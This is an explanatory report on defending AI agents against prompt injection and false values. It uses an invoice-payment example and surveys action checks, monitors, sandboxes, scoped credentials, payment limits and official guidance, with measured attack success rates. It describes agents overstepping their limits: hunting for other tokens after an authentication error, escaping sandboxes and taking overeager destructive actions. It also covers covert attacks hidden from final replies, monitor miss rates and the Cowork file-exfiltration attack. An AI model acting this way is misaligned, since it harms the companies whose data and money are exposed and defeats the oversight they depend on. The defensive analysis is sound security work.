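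Lim and colleagues tested three small models on AgentDojo. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 30.5% of cases without a defence and never with SPILLWAY. When not under attack, the agents completed 52% of legitimate tasks with SPILLWAY and 54% without it. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini completed an average of 45% of tasks while under attack, and no attack redirected an action. Lim and colleagues didn't run CaMeL for comparison.

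These results come from attacks that other researchers had already written, most of them for other targets. Some of SPILLWAY's removal rules match the wording of AgentDojo's standard attack, so the zero success rate for that attack partly reflects knowledge of the test. Recorded attacks from PISmith succeeded 0.6% of the time. An attacker who could practise against SPILLWAY itself would probably do better, particularly against the removal rules and the judge.

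Its formal guarantee assumes that the attacker can write only free text, but a stranger who emails the company also fills in a typed field, the sender's address. Lim and colleagues tested this with 126 attacks. The agent tried to write to the attacker once without the removal rules and never with them. The destination check stopped that one attempt only because the planted text also contained the attacker's address.

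Invoices are an awkward case for this design. The first check rejects a false account number in the supplier's email because it is free text. It would also reject the real account number that an honest invoice usually includes, for the same reason, even though the bank's records contain that number. The payment would then depend on a fixed rule or on the judge. In an early version without the removal rules, the judge approved a transfer to the attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill. Lim and colleagues added a rule that removes claims that a payee's account has changed. Two attacks still succeeded on 144 banking cases that they had not used in writing the rule.

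## How are actions checked before they run?

SPILLWAY checks a payment at the last point where the company can still stop it, after the model has proposed a tool call and before the harness attaches the bank token. At this point, called the tool boundary, the harness can run the call, refuse it, change it or ask a person. For example, it might replace the account number in a payment with the one in the company's records. If it refuses the call, it usually gives the model the reason, and the model can try something else.

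Suppose a thief's email has led the invoice assistant to propose this call:

```
schedule_payment(account="...7731", amount=4180, reference="INV-2291")
```

The supplier's saved account ends in 0452, so the account number is the only error in the call. Suppose also that a line in the same email leads the assistant to propose emailing the contract to a stranger. Most published checks would probably stop the assistant from sending the contract, but far fewer would stop the payment, because the manager did ask for a payment.

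### Rules written in advance

The simplest check is a set of rules that ordinary code applies to each tool and its arguments. Progent, which Tianneng Shi and colleagues released in 2025, controls agents with permission rules of this kind. A rule for the bank tool might be:

```
allow schedule_payment if
    account is in saved_payees and
    amount <= 5000 and
    reference is not in paid_invoices
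otherwise ask the manager
```

This rule stops the payment to 7731 however convincing the email is. It also stops the assistant from paying a reminder as if it were a new bill. But it would allow a payment of €4,900 on a bill for €4,180, or a payment to a different saved supplier, because it doesn't check the payment against what the manager asked for today.

Rules that fit today's task have to come from the manager's request, and it generally takes a language model to write them. The rules then run as code, but they can be wrong if the model misreads the request. They can also block steps that turn out to be necessary, which may be why agents completed so few AgentDyn tasks with Progent.

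People also loosen rules that interrupt them. Claude Code users can write rules that let chosen shell commands (instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule by June 2026. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive in practice.

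### Tests of what caused a call

Task Shield, MELON and AttriGuard check tool calls without needing a rule for every tool. Task Shield blocks any proposed call that doesn't serve the user's task. MELON flags calls that don't depend on the user's request. AttriGuard replays a step under altered conditions to estimate how much the external text, rather than the user's request, caused the call.

*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested Task Shield on 949 AgentDojo cases with each of four models. The paper's own attack succeeded in 32–55% of cases without a defence and in 4–20% with Task Shield.

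All three methods are well suited to stopping the email to the stranger, which does nothing for the manager's task and happens only because of the planted line. They are less suited to stopping the payment to 7731, because it serves her task and the assistant wouldn't have proposed a payment if she hadn't asked for one. When Wang and colleagues tested parameter poisoning on Qwen3.6-27B, the attacker's value got through in 79% of cases with MELON and 74% with AttriGuard, compared with 93% without a defence.

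A call can also depend on outside text and still be legitimate. If the manager asks the assistant to send Alice the quarterly report, it has to take the file's identifier from a search result. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) uses this example to argue that what induces an action and what authorizes it are separate matters. It proposes a system called SARA, which keeps separate records of the two:

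1. SARA turns the manager's request into a contract that lists the permitted operations, their scope and any values she stated.
2. A separate model reads each tool result without seeing the request and reports whether the text proposes an action. If the invoice says "please pay €4,180 into account 7731", SARA records the proposed tool and values but blocks nothing yet.
3. From then on, SARA reviews every call with an outside effect, such as a payment or an email.
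4. A value that entered as part of an outsider's proposed action gains no support from turning up again later, for example in a file that the assistant has saved.

A reviewed call runs only if

Auth = *G* ∧ *C* ∧ *A*

where *G* means that the contract covers the call, *C* that the objects it depends on came from earlier authorized calls, and *A* that every argument has acceptable support. Account 7731 fails the last condition, because its only source is the invoice's own request for payment.

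The result depends on how the invoice is worded. If it lists 7731 under "bank details" without asking for anything, the separate model may find no proposed action, and SARA would then run the payment without a full review. The paper excludes attacks that work purely through data. SARA could also block payment of an honest invoice. If the invoice asks for payment into 0452, the rule in step 4 prevents the company's own payee record from supporting that number, so the payment would depend on whether SARA treats "the packaging supplier" as authorizing the saved account.

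The table compares several checks, with CaMeL for reference. The first two columns of figures come from the SARA paper's tests on AgentDyn with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The last column comes from Wang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3.6-27B, so results for the two kinds of attack are only roughly comparable.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Injected commands that succeeded | False values that succeeded |
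|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 30.9% | 93.1% |
| ClawGuard (rules from the user's goal) | 65% | 6.6% | not tested |
| MELON | 59% | 0.5% | 79.2% |
| AttriGuard | 64% | 1.2% | 73.6% |
| SARA | 67% | 0.6% | not tested |
| CaMeL | 49% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

MELON and AttriGuard stop nearly all the commands but few of the false values. CaMeL stops both but completes the fewest tasks, at 49%. Li and colleagues measured zero for CaMeL on AgentDyn. The two evaluations used different models and task sets of different sizes, and may have configured CaMeL differently.

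SARA's low attack success rate for injected commands was measured on four fixed styles of attack, so it is weak evidence of how well SARA would stop an attacker who practises against it. Checking individual arguments helps even against injected commands. Without that check, attacks on GPT-4o mini in AgentDyn succeeded 2.7% of the time instead of 0.2%. SARA's extra model calls roughly double the amount of text the models process.

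### Tracing each argument to its source

Wang and colleagues built AuthorityFlow specifically to defend against false values. It builds on their idea that a source may have the authority to settle one fact but not another. A model divides tool results into passages that each have a single origin and decides which facts each passage may settle for the current task. AuthorityFlow then freezes these decisions so neither the proposed values nor a later justification can change them.

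When the assistant proposes the payment, AuthorityFlow traces each argument back to the facts and passages behind it. It accepts a fact *f* with evidence *E* only if

*V*(*f*) = *S*(*E*, *f*) ∧ *Auth*(*E*, *f*)

is true, where *S* means that the evidence supports the fact and *Auth* that its source may settle it. The thief's email does support the claim that the account ends in 7731, so *S* is true. But only the payee record may settle the account number, so *Auth* is false and AuthorityFlow blocks the call.

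On Wang and colleagues' benchmark of 144 cases, AuthorityFlow cut the success rate of false values from 93% to 9% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 58% to 6% for GPT-4o. Without attacks, Qwen completed 83% of the tasks with AuthorityFlow and 90% without it. With CaMeL, only one attack on Qwen succeeded, but Qwen completed only 44% of the tasks.

With AuthorityFlow, Qwen completed only 27% of users' tasks under attack, because blocking an action, such as a bill payment, can leave the task unfinished. Adding a step that proposed a corrected value and reran the check raised the completion rate to 58%.

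AuthorityFlow's protection depends heavily on which model does the checking. Replacing Qwen with Llama 3.3 70B as the checker raised the attack success rate from 9% to 24%. The researchers also say the checker needs to be more robust against adversarial reasoning.

For the packaging invoice, the written rule about saved payees would block the same payment with one line of code and no model. AuthorityFlow is more useful when there is no list of acceptable values, such as when an assistant must take a meeting's location from one of several messages.

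### Models that review actions

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, a separate group from the one behind AuthorityFlow, look for the text that led to a suspicious call. At each step, the agent predicts up to three tools that it might need next. If it then proposes a different tool, ActGuard measures how much each passage it has read contributed to the change. In simplified form, the score for a passage *s* is

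Δ(*s*) = log [*P*(*f* | *H*) / *P*(*f* | *H*∖*s*)] − log [*P*(*g* | *H*) / *P*(*g* | *H*∖*s*)]

where *f* is the proposed tool, *g* the expected one, *H* the context and *H*∖*s* the context with the passage hidden. Suppose that hiding one line of the supplier's email lowers the probability of sending mail from 60% to 1% and raises the probability of scheduling a payment from 30% to 90%. The score is then about 5.2. Any score above zero sends the line to a second model, which decides whether it is an injection. If it is, ActGuard hides only that line and lets the agent choose again, so the assistant can still use the rest of the invoice.

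If the agent predicted the tool, ActGuard searches the tool results for the values in the call and sends the matching passages to the second model. ActGuard would find 7731 in the email. But the second model looks for malicious instructions, and a bank detail is not an instruction, so the payment might still go through.

With DeepSeek V4 Flash on AgentDyn, ActGuard reduced the attack success rate from 51% to 2%. Under attack, the agent completed 47.5% of its tasks, up from 35%, but the average time per task rose from 54 to 106 seconds. Repeating the planted text many times or addressing it to the second model did not raise the attack success rate, but both were much weaker tests than the attack search that Nasr and colleagues used.

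Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a model-based check in real use. The check is a classifier, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that reviews shell commands, web requests and other consequential calls. Reading files and editing them inside the project skip this review. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, it reconsiders at greater length before deciding. The table shows the error rates at each stage.

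| Stage | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but misses a larger share of dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

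A false alarm does little harm because the agent gets the reason for the refusal and can try another approach. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user.

The check can also prevent harm when there is no attacker. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent hit an authentication error and began searching the computer for other tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did. Auto mode blocks this because the user never authorized the search.

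BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test with much worse results. Researchers gave the agent 128 variants of four routine tasks, such as cancelling a job or cleaning up branches, and varied how specific and how risky each request was. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81%. It missed 70% of the dangerous actions that reached the classifier. A model labelled the actions, and people checked some of the labels. Neither this set nor Anthropic's is a random sample of ordinary work, but the gap between the results suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on what users ask for and how clearly they ask.

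The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. The supplier's email therefore can't influence the classifier directly, and neither can the agent's justification for a bad decision. This works well for the contract, because sending it to a stranger doesn't fit the manager's request, whatever the email said.

This kind of reviewer works badly for the payment because it would see the account number but not where it came from, a limitation Anthropic accepts. If the reviewer has no other way to tell 7731 from 0452, it must block both with the same probability. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian described this trade-off for agents, and it also applies to the reviewer here. The company could avoid it by giving the reviewer the list of saved payees.

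### No successes in 129 environments

In a browsing test with auto mode on, attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 environments, compared with 11 without safeguards. The small sample is one reason this result doesn't establish that the true success rate is zero.

The testers also made only ten attempts in each environment. An attack with a 1% chance of working each time would fail all ten about 90% of the time. VentureBeat reports that in a computer-use test of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attack success rate with safeguards reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt.

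Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run a test with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even with permission checks off, attacks on its latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

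The effect of an action check is clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's Auto-review mode. The attacks were developed against Claude Opus 4.7, so stronger attacks may be possible against any of these models.

Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. The attack targets coding, so it doesn't contradict the browsing result, but it shows that a zero in one test is weak evidence about attacks the test didn't include.

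### When should a person decide?

A person reviewing an action can use information that the harness doesn't have. The manager may know that the supplier has changed banks, or she can phone the supplier to ask. Her attention is limited, so the company has to choose which tool calls to send her.

The strongest candidates for approval are actions that the company can't undo and whose important details came from outside, such as a payment to a new account. A change to the payee record is also a strong candidate, even though it moves no money, because later checks rely on that record. The agent doesn't need approval to search the mailbox, draft a reply, or make a payment that goes to a saved account, is within the limit, and matches the contract.

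The approval request should also include details that help the manager tell an honest payment from a fraudulent one. "Pay the packaging supplier's invoice?" describes both equally well. A useful request would show that €4,180 will go to an account ending in 7731, that this number came from an email, that the saved account ends in 0452 and that the bank may be unable to reverse the payment. The harness should build this message from the call itself and the company's records. If the assistant writes it, the manager is exposed to the same persuasive explanations that Anthropic withholds from its classifier.

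There is good evidence that people approve too readily when requests are frequent. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do push back on decisions about the overall approach.

Anthropic also had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, but only the request's text had changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers stopped the command in 143 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

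The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a manager spending her company's money. Anthropic was also promoting the product that performed better. The decline over a session is more believable because it matches how people commonly click through repeated warnings.

Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

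Frequent approval requests also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

The company could let the assistant act freely and have the manager read its report afterwards. Lee, Kim and Lee's study shows why this is a poor substitute for approval. They divided successful attacks into overt ones, which the agent's final reply revealed, and covert ones, which it didn't. The attack success rate is the sum of the two:

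ASR = CSR + OSR

where CSR is the rate of covert successes and OSR the rate of overt ones.

Without a defence, 47–80% of the new attack's successes were covert, depending on the model. With Task Shield, far fewer attacks succeeded, but 74–96% of those that did were covert. On Qwen3-235B, for example, 11.2% of attacks succeeded, and 10.8% succeeded covertly. A company that judged Task Shield only by final replies would therefore miss most of its failures.

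A model made these judgements, but Lee and colleagues compared a sample with human labels and found good agreement. Their measure covers only the final reply, so a user who saw each tool call might notice an attack that they count as covert. A request for approval shows the manager the call before it runs, so she can still stop it if she reads the request.

### Is approval worth the attention it takes?

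One way to decide is to compare the manager's time with the loss that her review would prevent. If *p* is the chance that a call is wrong, *H* the loss that the company couldn't recover and *c* the chance that she catches the mistake, the expected benefit of asking is

*p* × *H* × *c*

Suppose one in 10,000 routine payments is wrong and each payment is for €4,180. If the manager catches mistakes as rarely as the testers did, asking her to approve each payment saves the company about six cents per payment, but five seconds of her time costs about seven cents at €50 an hour. She would approve nearly all of the 2,000 invoices a year, and that habit would make her less likely to notice one she should reject.

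Suppose that one in 50 requests to pay a new account is fraudulent, and that a ten-minute phone call catches 90% of those. The call saves about €75 on average and costs about €8. These figures are invented, but even if fraud were one-fifth as common, the call would still save more than it costs.

The phone call protects the company more than the approval button does. If the manager only rereads the thief's email, she has no better evidence than the assistant had. She needs to call a number the company already had on file, because the email may also include a false phone number.

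## How can damage be limited when the other controls fail?

Suppose a detector misses the false account number, the model uses it, and the manager approves the payment to account 7731 without phoning the supplier. The company's loss then depends on limits that hold whatever the model does or the manager approves, such as a cap on how much the bank tool can send, and on whether the company can still cancel the order.

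Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case where only limits on the agent's file and network access would have helped. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work but included a step to read stored cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 repeat runs, the agent sent the credentials 24 times. Because the instruction came from the user, there was no planted text for a detector to find. Anthropic concluded that the only reliable defences were to block the outgoing request and keep the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

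### Sandboxes for files, programs and network

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. In Claude Code, the operating system enforces the file limits, so a command to change a protected file fails even if the agent read text that persuaded it to run the command.

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the default sandbox settings for shell commands and every program they start. Commands can write only inside the project's folder, but they can read almost every file on the computer unless the user denies access. They reach the network through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows connections to approved domains and asks the user about new ones.

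Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced the sandbox, explains why it must limit both file and network access. Without the network limit, a misled agent could read a private key and send it out. If only network access were limited, the agent could regain it by altering a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox. The default settings leave most secrets readable, so they rely heavily on the network limit.

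With these defaults, the agent at PocketOS could still have read the token it found. Its request to Railway would have prompted Crane for permission, unless he had already approved Railway's domain, which is plausible because PocketOS hosts its product there.

Commands that stay inside the sandbox can run without asking the user for permission, and Anthropic found that this cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Fewer prompts may help people read each one properly, since the testers in Anthropic's approval study became less careful as requests accumulated. But the 84% figure doesn't measure how many accidents or thefts the sandbox prevents.

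Some defaults favour convenience over protection. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the agent may ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. Administrators can switch off both behaviours. Anthropic notes that the agent's built-in file tools and its Model Context Protocol servers run outside this sandbox, so a company that wants to confine them has to isolate the whole program.

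Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, uses a stronger boundary because its users may not be able to judge a shell command. It runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) that can access only the folders the user has shared. The user can share a folder as read-only, or allow changes but not deletions. The second setting would have protected the password backup in Qu and colleagues' scenario, although an agent could still destroy a file's contents by overwriting it.

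Isolation also makes monitoring harder for defenders. Companies found that their security software couldn't inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

Sandboxes can fail as well. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape one to finish a task. It also received three reports of flaws that let settings in a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. It fixed the flaws so that those settings load only after the user agrees.

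In the packaging invoice example, a sandbox would protect the company's computers from a malicious attachment, but it would do little to stop the payment, which happens at the bank with a valid token.

### Credentials that fit the task

A company can reduce what that token allows in several ways. The table applies four of them to the invoice assistant.

| Design | What changes | What a misled assistant could still do |
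|---|---|---|
| Scopes set for each task | The assistant can read the supplier's messages and one contract folder, and can pay only the supplier's saved account. It can't send mail, edit files or pay anyone else | Pay the supplier the wrong amount |
| Short lifetimes | The bank token works for ten minutes per invoice instead of all year | Misuse the token during those ten minutes |
| A credential broker | The bank token never enters the model's context or any file the assistant can open | Request any payment that the broker's rules allow |
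| A separate identity | The assistant has its own bank login, without the manager's right to add payees | Anything that its own login permits |

Short token lifetimes give little protection against an injection that arrives during the task the token authorises. If an assistant received a ten-minute token for each of 2,000 invoices a year, the tokens would be valid for about 333 hours, or 4% of the year. An assistant summarising mail at another time couldn't pay anyone, but it would read a false invoice while paying invoices, when it has a valid token.

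A broker is a program that holds the real credential and uses it on the agent's behalf. Claude Code's web version has one for GitHub:

1. The agent works in a sandbox that contains no GitHub token. To upload code, it sends the broker a request with a limited credential.
2. The broker checks the credential and the request, for example that the code is going to the branch the user configured.
3. If both are acceptable, the broker attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub.

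The invoice assistant's harness already attaches the bank token, so the model doesn't need to see it. A broker adds a check on each request and keeps the token away from any code the assistant runs. It could also apply limits that ordinary scopes can't express, such as showing the assistant only the packaging supplier's messages. If a planted instruction got the assistant to reveal its entire context, the attacker still wouldn't have the bank token.

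Giving the assistant a separate identity lets the company cut it off without locking out the manager. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. The machine instead receives a narrower token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke independently. Anthropic considers it unsettled whether agents should have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions, and expects the answer may be a mixture.

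Giving an agent a separate identity would distinguish its actions from a manager's, but would not show whether a payment had been misdirected. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which a purchasing agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

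### Links that carry data

If the invoice assistant can open web pages, it can leak part of the contract by putting that text in a web address it opens. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how ChatGPT guards against this. OpenAI runs a crawler that records public web addresses and has no access to users' conversations. Before an agent loads an address automatically, the system checks whether the crawler has already seen that exact address.

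The agent can load a page or image if its address is known to have been public independently of the conversation, because such an address is much less likely to contain the user's secrets. Otherwise, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. For example, a bank's public page of exchange rates would load, but the same address with a contract clause added to the end would not match a known public address.

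OpenAI rejected the simpler rule of allowing only well-known sites. Many of these sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link to a trusted domain can lead to an attacker's site. A short list of allowed sites would also produce frequent warnings, and people would learn to click through them without reading.

OpenAI claims only that the safeguard stops an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the URLs it fetches. It doesn't claim that the page is truthful or free of planted instructions, and a user can still open an unverified link after seeing the warning. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, an independent assessment, calls the safeguard a significant improvement but warns that small leaks remain possible and that some of OpenAI's developers might not apply it.

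In March 2026, OpenAI said that the wider mechanism, Safe Url, detects when information from a conversation would be sent to a third party. The system then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the action. It covers searches and page visits in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, and page visits and bookmarks in the Atlas browser. The confirmation request is more useful than a general warning about a link because it shows the user what would be sent.

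### Approved destinations can still leak

A list of approved destinations doesn't control who receives data sent there. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated this two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork. Willison (2026) covered the demonstration on 14 January.

A user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents, then uploaded a file containing hidden instructions. Cowork followed them and sent a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval. The virtual machine blocked most of the internet but allowed Anthropic's service, which Cowork needs to work. That service also accepts file uploads from any customer, including the attacker.

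The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. PromptArmor also got Claude Opus 4.5 to leak customer records by the same route in a different scenario, so using a more resistant model didn't prevent the leak. According to PromptArmor, Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in Anthropic's chat product before Cowork existed, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

Anthropic now recommends treating each approved domain as permission to use every function it offers. The same problem arises with any service where outsiders can hold accounts. A company that approves a file-sharing site lets its agent reach every customer's folders there, and one that approves a mail server lets the agent write to any recipient. Anthropic's sandbox documentation similarly warns about broad domains such as GitHub's. The sandbox's standard proxy doesn't inspect the contents of encrypted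 traffic.

Anthropic fixed the Cowork leak with a second proxy inside the virtual machine. It passes requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry that session's own token, which blocks requests made with an attacker's credential. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from those of other customers. This closes one route, but other approved domains still need their own checks. Similarly, the invoice assistant's broker would have to check the company account and the payee as well as the connection to the right bank.

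### The largest possible loss

Limits on payments are easier to evaluate than limits on data because the company can calculate the most it could lose. Suppose its account holds €600,000, the bank tool allows €50,000 per payment, and the assistant can make 30 payments an hour. The manager reviews payments at 9 a.m. each working day. In the worst case, a fault or an attack begins just after Friday's review, nobody checks the payments for 72 hours, and the bank recovers nothing.

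The company could add a cap of €5,000 per payment, a limit of €40,000 on orders placed in each 24 hours, and a 24-hour hold during which it can cancel an order. With all three, the maximum loss is

*L* = min(*B*, *c* × *r* × (*T* − *h*), *D* × (*T* − *h*)/24)

where *B* is the balance, *c* the cap, *r* the number of payments per hour, *T* the hours until the review, *h* the hold and *D* the daily limit. The formula works when *T* − *h* is a whole number of days, as it is here. The hold is subtracted because the manager can still cancel anything ordered in the last *h* hours.

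| Controls | One wrong payment | Repeated wrong payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | €50,000 | €600,000 |
| Cap | €5,000 | €600,000 |
| Daily limit | €40,000 | €120,000 |
| Hold | €50,000 | €600,000 |
| Cap and daily limit | €5,000 | €120,000 |
| Cap and hold | €5,000 | €600,000 |
| Daily limit and hold | €40,000 | €80,000 |
| Cap, daily limit and hold | €5,000 | €80,000 |

The cap greatly reduces the loss from a single mistake. But nobody would be watching the payments, so the cap would only delay the loss of the whole balance, from 24 minutes (12 payments) to four hours (120 payments).

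The 24-hour hold alone does not help, because payments ordered on Friday leave the account on Saturday. Holding payments until the manager's next review would reduce every figure in the table to zero, provided she recognised the false ones. The company would pay some invoices up to three days later, which rarely matters when they are due in weeks.

The daily limit can't go much lower. At 2,000 invoices a year averaging €4,180, the company pays about €33,000 per working day, so even a €40,000 limit would delay some payments at busy times. With only a daily limit, the loss would be €120,000. Blocking orders from the end of Friday until the manager's review on Monday morning would cut that to €40,000 and barely disrupt the company's business.

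These limits restrict how fast the company can lose money, but the total loss still depends on how soon someone notices. A thief who sent one false invoice for €4,900 a month would stay below all of them and take €58,800 in a year. The assistant must not be able to change the limits, so they belong in the bank's settings or the broker. They also need to cover every route to the money, unlike Railway's deletion delay, which applied only to the dashboard.

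### Stopping a run and undoing its work

Staging changes is the equivalent of a hold for files. The assistant edits a copy of the contract, and the original stays in use until someone accepts the new version. The company can also save a copy of all its files, called a snapshot, before each run and restore it if something goes wrong. The agent's credential must not allow the agent to delete the snapshots. At PocketOS, one request deleted both the live data and the volume's backups.

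Restoring a snapshot has side effects. If the company restored Monday morning's copy of the shared drive on Monday evening, it would also lose the day's legitimate edits. Restoring the payment records wouldn't bring back money that had left the bank, and it might make a paid invoice appear unpaid, so the assistant could pay it again.

Stopping an agent midway takes some planning too. Yue's typed messages didn't stop her agent from deleting mail, because the model still had to act on them. A stop control should work outside the model, and for the invoice assistant it might work in this order:

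1. The harness stops issuing tool calls, including those from any copies of the agent.
2. The broker revokes the assistant's tokens, so that calls already on their way fail if the service hasn't accepted them.
3. The bank tool cancels every order still on hold.
4. Someone compares the log with the bank's records to find out which steps finished, then corrects any that are half done.

The fourth step matters because the assistant can be interrupted after sending a payment but before recording it. If it simply restarted, it might send the money again. The bank tool would prevent this by rejecting a second payment for the same invoice number, as long as it checks the bank's records rather than the assistant's notes.

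The company should also check the agent's memory before it restarts, because restoring the files wouldn't remove a false account number from its saved notes.

Some harms can't be undone, especially disclosure, such as a leak of the contract's prices. The company may recover a payment through the bank or the courts. A correction doesn't unsend an email, and restored data can arrive too late to be useful, as it did for the customers who came to collect their rental cars. Undo is therefore a reasonable main safeguard for drafts and file edits, but limits on outgoing data have to work before anything leaves.

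### Logs that record what the agent had read

An ordinary log records a misled agent's action as a successful, authorized call. A more useful log links each action to the content that came before it. For the false payment, it might contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay €4,180 to the account ending in 7731 |
| Identity and task | Invoice assistant, acting on the manager's request of 09:14 |
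| Source of the account number | Supplier's email, read at step 3 |
| Other content in the context | Saved copies of the results from steps 1 to 9 |
| Approval | Manager, 09:21 |

With this record, the company could search for every other action the assistant took after reading the same email. If the assistant had saved the account number in March and used it in April, the company could trace April's payment back to the stranger who supplied the number. The record would show what the assistant had read before it acted, which is strong evidence about the cause but not proof.

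The Australian Signals Directorate recommends recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. It also advises keeping agents in environments where they can't write to the logs, and requiring a person to review any request to delete logs. The agency acknowledges that full records are large, repetitive and hard to search. They would also contain copies of the private messages and contracts that the company is trying to protect, so access to the records needs to be limited too.

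Investigators can spread an attack by accident. After Anthropic's phishing exercise, staff shared the successful prompt in an internal chat, and someone pointed out that some agents read that chat. Staff then added a marker to the text so that they would notice if an agent picked it up. A company that asks an agent to search its logs takes the same risk, because the logs include the attacker's text.

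### What official guidance recommends

In December 2025, the NCSC advised companies to reduce the impact of prompt injection as well as its likelihood. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give more detailed advice in joint guidance that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. They advise companies to give agents only the access their work requires, use credentials that expire when the job is complete, and check permissions at each request instead of only at startup. They also recommend isolating high-risk agents, limiting how fast agents can act, and keeping earlier versions to return to. They say that, until standards mature, companies should prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

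Under the guidance, organisations should also use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which seems to exclude an assistant with access to a bank account. But it also recommends controls for riskier work, including agreement among several agents for moderate stakes, with human approval added for high stakes. Agreement among agents may protect less than it appears to, because the same planted text can mislead several models. For example, agents that all read the supplier's email might all accept the false account number.

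In August 2026, the NCSC urged organisations to use sandboxes, human oversight and tight access controls (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices include retaining evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, and verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say it may also apply to those that deploy them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists technical measures, including infrastructure that is used once and discarded, strict lists of network destinations, and ways to terminate an agent quickly.

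The document's definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, including through prompt injection. A false payment would count if the assistant made it on its own, but not if a thief's email caused it. The company might not know which had happened until it read the logs, and it would need to stop the assistant and cancel the payment either way.

NIST published ten principles for agent identity on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the principles include giving each agent an identity distinct from its user's, making its access minimal, temporary and revocable, and keeping records that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. Its cybersecurity centre was still collecting comments on the project in November, according to NCCoE's *Software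 and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.
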